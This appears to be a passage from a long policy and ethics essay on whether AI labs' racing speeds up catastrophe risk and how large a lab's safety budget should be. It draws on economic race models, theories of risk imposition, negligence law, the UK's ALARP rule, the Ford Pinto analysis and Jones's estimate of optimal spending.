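Critics of Anthropic reply that every company that joins the race speeds it up. A strong new competitor gives the others a reason to release models sooner and test them less. Its research findings may leak, and its success may persuade more companies and governments that they need their own AI programmes. If growth does harm *h* in these ways, the left side of the test has to exceed *v*₀ + *h*. In the first row of the table, where deferring only breaks even, any such harm makes deferring a loss.

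Economic models mostly support the critics. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume that firms divide limited resources between speed, which raises their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely but slows them down. In their model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed and the risk rises. Above a certain number, firms race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

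Gan's model gives a sense of how large the effect could be. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's value, so each lab bears only part of the risk it creates. A lab that arrives early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. For example, a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals has a 55 percent chance instead of 33 percent.

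| Number of labs | Compute used for capability research | Length of the development period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 percent | 27.7 months | 53 percent |
| 3 | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| 4 or 5 | 95 percent | 14.6 months | 81 percent |

These figures follow from Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. He takes the 75 percent and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and sets the strength of competition so that three labs choose to use half of their compute for capability research. He also assumes that adding a lab doesn't change the total risk at a given speed, so the whole increase in the table comes from faster racing.

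The same figures apply to Anthropic's bet. If the third lab's own system carries no risk, but its presence makes the other two race as fast as they do in the three-lab case, the probability of catastrophe is about 60 percent. This compares with 75 percent with an ordinary third lab and 53 percent with only two labs. Joining the race therefore lowers the risk only if the chance that another company would otherwise have become the third lab is more than about one in three. If the careful lab's system carries half the usual risk, that chance has to be above about 70 percent.

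This objection is stronger against founding a lab than against keeping one going. In Gan's calculation, a fifth lab doesn't speed up the other four because they are already using all the compute they can for capability research. If so, one careful lab leaving the race would do little to slow it.

A careful lab could also make up for the harm by sharing safety methods with its rivals, though the rivals may use some of the added safety to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive at every lab would cut the risk from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept the same speed. But they respond by raising capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their compute, so the risk falls only to 66 percent.

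There is also a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. Falling behind led people to make unsafe choices. The experimenters had also planned in advance to test for a difference between high-risk and low-risk versions of the game, but the data did not support one. Executives may not behave like participants in a game. If they do, a careful lab that overtakes its rivals could make those rivals less careful, and a careful lab that falls behind may itself be tempted to take less care.

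### How much safety a lead can buy

A lead helps in some of these models because the leader can slow down and still win. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume that each team has a given capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

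Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *L*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can win by choosing a level just below *s* − *L*. Doing so is worth about *s* − *L* to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

*s* ≤ *L* / *e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity (*e* = 1), the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80 percent. If *e* is 0.4, the risk falls to 50 percent. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the same model, also relates the risk to the gap between the top two firms.

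This supports the idea that a lead can let a lab put more into safety, but a careful lab that closes in on the leader may increase the risk. If it narrows the gap from 0.2 to 0.1, the risk at maximum enmity rises from 80 to 90 percent, whichever of the two is ahead. The second team's temptation to overtake limits how safe the leader can be, so a leader can't become safer just by caring more about safety than its rivals do. It would need a larger lead, or rivals who minded losing less, perhaps because the winner had agreed to share the profits.

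More resources don't always make the winner safer either. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study developers who buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Cheaper compute lets them build stronger systems, but it lowers safety if the effort needed to make a system safe rises steeply enough with its performance. For instance, if doubling performance quadruples the effort needed for the same level of safety, a developer that doubles both its performance and its safety effort has only half the effort it needs. In the deferral test, *g* may be 1, but *v*₁ would have fallen by half or more.

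Jensen and his co-authors find that a large enough outside subsidy to a single developer can pay for both winning and a high level of safety. But a lab that creates its own advantage by cutting safety research has to make up for the lost research before that advantage can improve safety.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but lowers the risk only if the number of firms is below a critical level, and raises it above that level. The reinvestment argument would then work only in a concentrated industry, and it is not clear whether frontier AI is one.

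These models are more informative about the value of a lead than about the value of revenue, and none directly tests the claim that revenue will pay for later safety work. Gan leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoffs and keeps their safety effort fixed. Fudenberg and Koh include profits but assume that safety improves at the same rate whatever the firms earn.

### When one lab's restraint lowers the total risk

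*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that a lab in a race to AGI gets no protection from catastrophe by waiting if every lab's system is equally dangerous and only the first to arrive matters. Another lab would create the same risk. The conclusion changes if the labs' risks add up, if rivals are more or less careful than the lab that waits, or if they slow down in response.

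Gan considers the case in which the risks add up. One of three labs cuts its capability research and the other two adjust. The last column below follows from his formulas for arrival dates and the prize.

| Restrained lab's capability research | Rivals' capability research | Catastrophe risk if one lab slows | Catastrophe risk if all three slow | Restrained lab's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
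| 50 percent (no restraint) | 50 percent | 75 percent | 75 percent | 33 percent |
| 10 percent | 46 percent | 68 percent | 52 percent | 19 percent |
| 5 percent | 44 percent | 65 percent | 40 percent | 14 percent |
| 0.06 percent | 35 percent | 57 percent | 6 percent | 1 percent |

A single lab that almost stops its capability research lowers the risk by 18 percentage points, which is 27 percent of what a rule for all three labs would achieve, but it gives up almost any chance of leading. About 14 of the 18 points come from removing most of the lab's own risk, and only about 4 from the rivals slowing down. One lab's restraint lowers the total risk mainly because Gan assumes that each lab's system is a separate source of danger.

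Rivals might also speed up. In Gan's model, they slow down in response to a small amount of restraint only if the prize is large compared with what a lab keeps without winning. With three labs, the prize has to be more than three times as large, and with four, more than eight times. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down when a firm credibly commits to slower and safer development, and that this can leave every firm better off.

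The response depends on what rivals expect to happen next. Fudenberg and Koh model this with two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. The firms' top speed is 1, and a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *s*. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's. The result depends on the effective hazard λ, the constant rate of disaster that would make endless racing worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual, changing risk.

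- If λ is below (1 − *s*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its own behaviour, and the firms can't keep to a safe pace permanently.
- If λ is between (1 − *s*)(α − β) and (1 − *s*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − *s*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing in all circumstances is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *s* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm that is at the safety threshold and slightly ahead of its rival. If the rival will stop racing once it catches up, the leader can slow down and both will stay at a safe pace. If the rival will keep racing, slowing down gives the leader only a short period of safety, and it loses its lead. It would then earn about 1.5 percent less than by racing immediately, so it races.

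People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes this, and Fudenberg and Koh's results give the objection some support. At intermediate hazards, each firm prefers to keep a safe pace if it can count on the other to do so. At low hazards, both firms earn more when they race than when both pace, so they face no dilemma, even if the race is terrible for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs the firms only their own profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took wider losses into account.

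Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. A firm that can develop a model for six months before its rival finds out can build a lead and keep it even after the rival starts racing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore think firms can benefit from revealing their internal progress, for example through independent evaluators inside the company. *Racing to the Precipice* found the opposite, that teams who know more about each other's capabilities take more risks. But the teams in its model choose their safety level only once, so they can't reward a rival's restraint or respond when it ends.

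Deferring safety research could also make a later joint slowdown less likely. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress in safety favours pacing. If the disaster rate is constant above the threshold, lowering *s*, the rate of safety progress, from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the hazard boundaries in their example from 0.5 and 1 to 0.6 and 1.2. Two firms facing a hazard of 0.55 could have kept to a safe pace before the change, but not after it. Fudenberg and Koh treat *s* as given, so their result applies to deferred research only to the extent that labs' own research determines how fast safety improves.

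Most of these results concern large changes in the pace of capability research, but a safety budget changes that pace only slightly. In Gan's contest between three equal labs, a lab that doubled its safety share from 6 to 12 percent would fall two and a half weeks behind, and its chance of winning the prize would drop from 33.3 to about 32.4 percent. If the prize depended four times as strongly on arrival dates, the chance would still be about 30 percent.

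## Whether a company may trade the risk it creates against other benefits

The comparisons so far treat a death that a lab causes as no worse than a death it fails to prevent. Many moral views reject this. According to them, a lab has to control the dangers it creates before it considers where else its resources would do good, so opportunity cost alone can't determine the size of the safety budget.

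### Endangering people and failing to help them

Suppose a factory owner can spend $1 million on a filter that would prevent, on average, one death among the factory's neighbours. The owner gives the money to a malaria charity instead and saves 200 children. Most people would still say that the owner wronged the neighbours, even though the donation saved far more lives than the filter would have.

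One explanation is that the neighbours have a claim on the owner that the children lack, because the owner profits from the factory that endangers them and could end the danger. Other people share any duty to donate, and it leaves some choice about which cause to support, while the duty not to poison the neighbours leaves no such choice. Another explanation is that nobody could feel secure if others were free to endanger them whenever the savings would do more good elsewhere.

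On this view, safety work on a lab's own models is like fitting brakes to a car. A carmaker isn't allowed to sell a car without brakes, so it doesn't ask whether the money for them would do more good as a donation. If brakes are expensive, it has to charge more or build fewer cars. Likewise, a lab without enough compute to make a model safe can release it later or build a less dangerous one.

The priority of not harming people over helping them covers only risks that the lab itself creates. When a lab pays for research on other companies' models, it is helping people rather than refraining from harming them, so it can weigh that spending against other ways of helping, such as buying malaria nets.

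The distinction between causing deaths and failing to prevent them also weakens the argument that safety testing does harm by delaying a model's benefits. If people die of cancer while a lab tests its model, the lab has failed to save them but hasn't killed them. Their deaths still matter, though less than deaths the model causes. It's hard to say how much less, and a lab that could cure cancer next week would need a very good reason to wait.

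Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, reply that the factory owner's donation leaves 199 more people alive. They can still support a firm rule against endangering others, because companies tend to overestimate the good they do and underestimate the harm. But for them the rule is only a means to better results, so it should allow exceptions when the evidence for the benefit is strong enough.

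Consequentialists and rights theorists also disagree about whether a lab may create a danger because a rival would create it anyway. For a consequentialist, that could justify going ahead. A rights theorist will answer that a driver may not speed through a village just because other drivers do. A lab has a better excuse if its presence makes the whole race safer, since the people it endangers then also benefit from its presence.

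### When a person may expose others to risk

The usual consequentialist rule permits a risk whenever the expected benefits exceed the expected harm, regardless of who benefits and who is harmed. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects with the example of a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in a repairman, who has a 90 percent chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 people nearby a 0.1 percent chance of dying. The rule requires sending the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse because sending him would be unfair to him. That isn't obviously right, since releasing the gas kills about nine more people on average, but the rule doesn't allow the manager even to consider whether the repairman is treated unfairly.

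Hansson also questions the usual argument for maximising expected value, that it gives the best results over many decisions. This holds for a seat belt law, which affects many accidents, but a nuclear war is too large to average out. The same is true of the extinction risk that was compared with malaria nets earlier.

In a rights-based theory, people who have a right that a lab not kill them may also have a right that it not risk killing them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of harm is enough to violate someone's rights. If any probability is enough, nobody may drive, because every driver slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian will die. A cut-off such as one in a million would avoid this. But as Nozick pointed out, the rights tradition holds that stealing even a pin violates someone's rights. A theory that counts even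 the smallest harm as a violation when it is certain to happen has no obvious way to set a minimum probability.

Hansson suggests that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that some conditions override it. He tries five, each an attempt to repair the one before:

1. The total benefits outweigh the risk. This would let a company endanger one person to enrich another.
2. The person at risk gains more than she loses. This would forbid driving, because she gains nothing from strangers' trips.
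3. She gains more than she loses, either from the activity itself or from a system in which several people run the same risk. She may drive too, so this permits driving. But it would still forbid a factory near her home that makes something she doesn't use.
4. The risk is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. She puts up with the factory near her, and people elsewhere put up with the factory that makes what she buys.
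5. The system is also equitable. Without this, a society could leave all its dangerous jobs to a lower class that is barely better off than it would be outside society.

Hansson adopts the fifth as a preliminary proposal. It allows people to drive, but it doesn't allow a company to sacrifice someone just because others would gain more than that person loses.

Large total benefits alone wouldn't satisfy this standard. If a life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-thousand risk of death costs an American $10,000. Suppose AI brings $50,000 to a third of the people it endangers and $500 to the rest. The average gain of $17,000 exceeds the $10,000 cost, which meets the first condition, but the two thirds who receive $500 are worse off. Meeting the later conditions would require lowering the risk or spreading the gains more widely.

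The proposal is vague, however, about how much the social system includes. A lab could argue that modern technology as a whole benefits nearly everyone and that AI is one part of it. Almost any single risk would then meet the condition. The condition is more useful if a lab must show that the people its models endanger gain from AI in particular.

### Judging a risk before or after the outcome

Contractualists ask whether an action can be justified to each person it affects. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an action is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People can object only on their own behalf, so ten million mild headaches can't outweigh one death. The test is clear when the results are certain, but contractualists disagree about whether to judge a risky action by each person's prospects beforehand or by what will foreseeably happen to someone.

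In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) discusses an example by the philosopher Johann Frick in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death. The third fully protects 999,000 children but is certain to fail for the other 1,000, whose names are known.

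Frick judges the choice by each child's prospects beforehand, and prefers the second vaccine. If life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 on a scale where full health is 10 and death is 0, the first vaccine gives each child 8 and the second gives an average of 9.99. Any parent thinking only of their own child would choose the second. Someone who judges by how the children actually fare would choose the first, because about 1,000 children will die under the second, and each has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg.

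Rüger thinks Frick's approach makes too much depend on whether we know who the victims will be. In his example, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, and you must choose between one hostage's death and injuries to the other 25 that lower each one's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If everyone knows which hostage would die, contractualists choose the injuries. If nobody knows, each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 if you choose the death and 9.52 if you choose the injuries, so judging by these expectations favours the death. Rüger sees no reason why hiding the victim's identity should matter.

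Judging afterwards also has a serious problem. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, considers people who live under flight paths and never fly. If ten million of them each face a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of severe injury from falling aircraft parts, about ten will be injured. Each of the ten loses more than any passenger would lose by staying at home, so judging afterwards seems to require a ban on air travel.

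Applied to AI, this approach is strict about small accidents and surprisingly lenient about extinction. Suppose a careless release raises everyone's chance of death by one in a million. If the deaths would happen separately, for instance through faulty medical advice, about 8,000 people will die. If the release instead has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, it will probably kill nobody. Each person has the same small complaint in both cases when we judge beforehand, but the separate deaths are much worse when we judge afterwards, because on Endörfer's account a full complaint requires a foreseeable harm, meaning that at least one person is nearly certain to suffer it.

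In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live under. That would give people some complaint against a small risk of extinction even if the disaster never happened, though the proposal doesn't settle how strong the complaint would be.

### Three rules with a stopping point

A duty not to endanger people can also demand too much. If safety had absolute priority, a lab would have to keep adding safety compute as long as doing so lowered the risk at all. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people, and each block of chips used for safety work costs $30 million and halves the remaining chance. The first block prevents five deaths in expectation. The eleventh prevents about 0.005, at about $6 billion per life, and still leaves some risk.

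Plain cost-benefit comparison stops when the next measure would cost everyone together more than the harm it prevents.

The American judge Learned Hand gave a similar rule for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Hand compared the burden of the precaution, *B*, with the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

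*B* < *PL*.

If the precaution would reduce the chance of an accident but not eliminate it, *P* is the reduction in probability. Courts use the formula to decide who pays after an accident, and the victim normally has to prove the case.

British law is stricter. Companies must reduce risks to workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal interpreted that phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about securing the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Under its interpretation, the owner may omit a safety measure only if the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

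The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, still uses this test. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a company may have to adopt a safety measure even if the costs exceed the benefits. It doesn't have to adopt every possible measure, and HSE accepts that some accidents will still happen. HSE has no formula for gross disproportion, but as a rule of thumb, its nuclear inspectors expect a company to adopt a measure that costs up to three times its benefits for risks to workers, twice its benefits for low risks to the public, and ten times its benefits for high risks to the public.

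To compare the rules, suppose a month-long experiment on our block might catch a flaw that would otherwise kill 400 people outside the lab. At $10 million per life, those deaths would be a loss of $4 billion, of which the lab would have to pay $500 million in compensation. As before, using the block costs the lab $30 million and its customers $40 million.

| Rule | Cost counted | Harm counted | Chance of catching the flaw above which the lab should run the experiment |
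|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own profit | $30 million | $500 million | 6 percent |
| Plain cost-benefit comparison | $70 million | $4 billion | 1.75 percent |
| Hand's formula | $30 million | $4 billion | 0.75 percent |
| Gross disproportion, factor of 2 | $30 million | $4 billion | 0.375 percent |
| Gross disproportion, factor of 3 | $30 million | $4 billion | 0.25 percent |
| Gross disproportion, factor of 10 | $30 million | $4 billion | 0.075 percent |

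Hand's formula would match plain cost-benefit comparison if the court counted the customers' loss as part of the burden. All the rules include the lab's opportunity cost, but under the British rule a dollar of that cost can count for as little as ten cents of harm. The British rule still limits how much the lab must do. In the example where each block halves the risk, it requires five blocks at a factor of 10, while Hand's formula requires one.

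HSE also limits what a company can count as a cost. Lost production counts, but the company has to keep it low, for example by making changes during planned maintenance. If the lab could rent another block in time for $14.4 million, it would have to use that figure instead of $30 million. A company can't refuse a measure because it can't afford it. HSE also gives extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, and contractualists who judge afterwards have trouble justifying that extra weight.

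Parliament wrote this duty for workplaces such as factories and mines, so applying it to an AI model is an analogy. Its legal basis may also be weaker than its wide use suggests. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that Edwards was a personal injury claim that predates the 1974 Act HSE enforces.

The British rule still seems the best of the three for risks that a lab creates and other people bear. If estimates of what safety research achieves differ by a factor of a thousand, a factor of 2 or 10 won't settle many arguments. The burden of proof will often matter more, and the British rule requires the company to show that it has done enough. A lab that couldn't say whether an experiment was worthwhile would normally have to run it. Critics can fairly object that this lets speculative dangers use up a lot of resources. HSE's answer is that companies need only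 consider reasonably foreseeable hazards.

### Ford's fuel-leak analysis

The most notorious calculation of this kind is usually linked to the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could leak and catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. In 1973, two Ford employees compared the cost of preventing fuel leaks with the benefits:

| | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 12.5 million vehicles at $11 each | $137.5 million |
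| Benefit | 180 deaths at $200,000, 180 serious burns at $67,000 and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 | $49.5 million |

"The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991), by the law professor Gary Schwartz, corrects the popular story that Ford calculated it would be cheaper to pay the Pinto's victims than to fix the car. That story owes much to a 1977 article in the magazine *Mother Jones*. The analysis it refers to covered fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions, in vehicles from all manufacturers. Its values for deaths and injuries came from the federal road safety agency and measured the loss to society, not what Ford would have to pay in court. Ford sent the analysis to that agency to argue against a proposed regulation. The Pinto had by then been on sale for about three years, so the analysis can't have guided the original design of its tank.

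The *Mother Jones* story also exaggerated the number of deaths, claiming that between 500 and 900 people had died in fires because of the Pinto's design. The agency found 27 deaths in rear-end collisions with fire up to mid-1977, and didn't establish how many of those people would have survived without the fire. The lower count doesn't show that the Pinto was safe, because tests after its launch had revealed leaks at fairly low speeds. The agency judged the fuel system defective in 1978, and Ford recalled 1.5 million cars.

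Ford's cost was about 2.8 times the benefit, so the modification fails both plain cost-benefit comparison and Hand's formula. It also narrowly fails the British rule of thumb if the risk to the public is low, because the factor is then 2. A factor of 3 or 10 would require the modification.

The result depends heavily on the dollar value assigned to a life. At about $690,000 per death instead of $200,000, the costs and benefits would have been equal. The $10 million used today is worth about $1.4 million in 1973 money, which would have made the benefits nearly twice the cost. But Americans were much poorer in 1973 and would have paid less for safety, so the right answer for that year is unclear.

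An agency considering an $11 part for every new car has to decide whether the part is worth having. Many people object to putting any price on a life, but refusing to write down a value only hides that judgement. The numbers in Ford's analysis were also unusually easy to defend, because the same people would have borne much of the cost and received much of the protection. A buyer would have paid $11 more to lower the chance of a fatal fire in the car by about 1 in 69,000.

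### Consent, compensation and insurance

An AI lab's customers choose to use its models, but other people bear part of the risk without having agreed to it. Requiring everyone's consent isn't practical, since any one of 8 billion people could veto a new model. Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts John Rawls, who thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, with John Harsanyi, who thought they would maximise expected utility. This approach therefore doesn't give a single answer about how much risk is acceptable.

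Approval by an elected government is a weaker form of consent, but better than a lab deciding for everyone. It leaves out foreigners and future generations. Ekeli suggests that, other things being equal, it is wrong to impose a risk on future people if the risk threatens their ability to meet basic physical needs and scientifically based scenarios support the concern. Extinction fits the first condition poorly because it would leave no future people with needs to meet. A lesser catastrophe that ruined farmland or water supplies would fit better, but critics of AI risk would dispute that scientifically based scenarios support the concern.

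Compensation can make some risks acceptable without consent. Endörfer describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to a falling aircraft part. Suppose the arm is worth $1 million to him and his lifetime risk of losing it this way was one in a million. If we judge the risk beforehand, he and everyone else under the flight path seem to be owed just $1 each, which Endörfer calls callous. If we judge it afterwards, we can permit air travel on the condition that injured people receive compensation for the harm they actually suffer. Paying $1 million to each of ten injured people costs the airlines the same as paying $1 to each of ten million people, but it compensates Jeb for the loss of his arm.

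A lab could promise to compensate the victims of small accidents, but not of catastrophes. At $10 million per death, a company worth $1.5 trillion could pay for at most 150,000 deaths, and it would probably be worth far less after such an accident. Nobody would be left to compensate after an extinction. Nozick also argued that some risks frighten people even when they know they would be compensated. Promising to pay for the damage can therefore justify permitting risky AI only for harms that would cost far less than the lab is worth.

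Insurance normally ensures that victims get paid, and the premium turns a risk to other people into a business expense. But insurers need a record of past losses to set a premium, and many separate policies so that the premiums from most customers can cover the losses of a few. No such record exists for a global AI catastrophe, which could ruin the insurer together with everyone it insures.

A lab's accounts will not include an insurance premium for the risk of extinction, so an executive who compares safety research with other projects has to add the cost of that risk separately.

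## How to work out the size of a safety budget

Once a lab has counted the cost of the risk it creates for other people, it can set its safety budget the way it sets any other budget. Under the marginal rule, it should keep raising the budget until the last dollar spent on safety does no more good than it would in its best other use.

Suppose a lab could use up to five blocks of chips for safety research next month. The first would do $90 million worth of good, and the next four would do $60 million, $40 million, $25 million and $10 million. The best other use of each block is worth $30 million. The lab should give safety research three blocks, because the fourth would add only $25 million and displace a use worth $30 million. The average over all five is $45 million, so an executive who looked only at the average would fund all five and lose a net $25 million on the last two.

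The rule can give the wrong answer when a project is useless below a certain size. If an experiment needs two blocks to work at all, the lab has to compare the whole experiment with the best other use of both blocks.

### What a company would spend and what society would want

Suppose AI has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, and every $10 billion spent on safety halves the chance that remains. Let *p*₀ be the initial risk, *H* the cost of halving it, and *V* the loss that whoever sets the budget would suffer in a catastrophe. After spending *x*, the risk is

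*p* = *p*₀ × 2^(−*x*/*H*),

and one more dollar lowers the expected loss by *Vp* ln 2 / *H* dollars. Spending should stop when this amount falls to one dollar, which happens at

*x* = *H* × log₂(*p*₀*V* ln 2 / *H*).

The quantity in brackets is what the first dollar buys. If it is below 1, the best budget is zero.

A company worth $1.3 trillion that counts only its own value has an expected loss of 5 percent of that, or $65 billion. Multiplying the loss by ln 2 (0.693) and dividing by $10 billion, the cost of one halving, gives 4.5, so the first dollar spent prevents $4.50 of expected loss. The base-2 logarithm of 4.5 is 2.17, so the company pays for 2.17 halvings, which cost about $22 billion.

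To estimate *V* for society, suppose each of 8.2 billion lives is worth $1 million. That is a tenth of the usual American figure, and it is lower because most people live in much poorer countries. *V* is then $8,200 trillion.

| Cost of halving the risk | Who decides | What the first dollar buys | Best budget | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Company | $4.50 | $22 billion | 1.1 percent |
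| $10 billion | Society | $28,000 | $148 billion | 0.00018 percent |
| $100 billion | Company | $0.45 | nothing | 5 percent |
| $100 billion | Society | $2,800 | $1.15 trillion | 0.0018 percent |

All the inputs are assumptions, but the gap between what is worth spending for the company and for society doesn't depend on the exact numbers. After the company has spent $22 billion, another $10 billion would halve the remaining 1.1 percent risk. That reduction is worth only $7.2 billion to the company, so it stops there. The same $10 billion would save 45 million lives in expectation, at about $220 each, compared with $3,500 per life saved for GiveWell's cheapest programme.

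The company's accounts leave out the deaths of its own employees, but counting 5,000 deaths at $10 million each adds only $50 billion to what the company stands to lose and raises its budget by about half a billion dollars. Competition widens the gap. If three such companies each create a third of the 5 percent risk, and each company's research reduces only its own share, each spends $5.9 billion and leaves 1.1 percentage points of risk, for a total of 3.3 percent.

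Because the budget depends on the logarithm of *V*, disagreements about the value of a life change it relatively little. Raising that value from $1 million to $10 million increases society's budget only from $148 billion to $181 billion. If every dollar would do two dollars' worth of good in its best other use, the best budget falls by the cost of one halving. That reduces the company's budget from $22 billion to $12 billion, but society's by only 7 percent.

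The cost of halving the risk matters much more. As this cost rises from $10 billion, the company at first spends a little more, up to a maximum of $24 billion, but once the cost passes $45 billion the company spends nothing. Society's budget keeps growing at costs far above $45 billion. So if safety research is very hard, a company can have good reason to give up on it even though society has good reason to spend more.

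Some safety research also improves products, so companies have reasons to do it whatever they think about extinction. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) reviewed papers from companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and used the companies' incentives to predict what they would work on next. It found nine papers on safety evaluations, two on systems that are safe by design, and none on the dangers of many AI systems interacting. The counts are two years old, but it still makes sense for outside funders to follow the paper's advice and support research that the companies are unlikely to do on their own.

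### Jones's estimate for the whole economy

Economists usually measure the benefit of safety with the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. An average American couldn't pay that much to avoid certain death, because it equals about 180 years of their consumption, at about $56,000 a year.

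In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values a life at $10 million because American government agencies use that figure or a higher one. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person ($85,000). He reasons that if the danger comes within 10 to 20 years, it could be appropriate to spend 5 to 10 percent of income each year on reducing it, depending on how well the spending works.

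He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. The comparison makes his figures less surprising, but he acknowledges there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount.

Jones then applies the marginal rule to a typical person who divides income between consumption and safety. The best share *s* satisfies

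*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *L*,

where *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, *δ* is the remaining risk, and *L* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With what Jones considers cautious values (0.01, 1 percent and 180), the right side is 1.8 percent, so people should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP.

His full model needs more assumptions. The baseline assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction at the end of ten years, only half of which is reducible. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the reducible part. The model counts only people alive today and gives them a risk-aversion coefficient of 2. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. For the United States, that is about $4.6 trillion a year.

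| Change from the baseline | Best spending (percent of GDP per year) | Risk left (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Initial risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Initial risk of 2 percent | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is reducible | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| Four fifths of the risk is reducible | 20.8 | 0.39 |
| A year's GDP removes 20 percent of the reducible risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
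| A year's GDP removes 80 percent of the reducible risk | 12.5 | 0.57 |
| Life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56 |

The best level of spending is lower than in the baseline if safety work is much less effective, because the money then achieves little, and also if it is much more effective, because a small amount is then enough. The baseline shares are so large partly because Jones assumes that halving the reducible risk costs a year of American GDP, about $29 trillion. That is nearly 3,000 times the $10 billion in the earlier illustration.

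Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from ranges he chose. The initial risk, for instance, ranged from 0 to 2 percent, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. When he allowed an initial risk of up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 13 percent.

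Zero is the right answer in Jones's model when

*ξ* × *T* × *W* < 1.

Here *ξ* is the fraction of the reducible risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, *T* is the number of years until the danger comes, and *W* is what people would pay to remove all of the reducible risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the initial risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the left side would be 0.3, and people should spend nothing. A sceptic about AI risk can therefore accept Jones's method and reject his conclusion.

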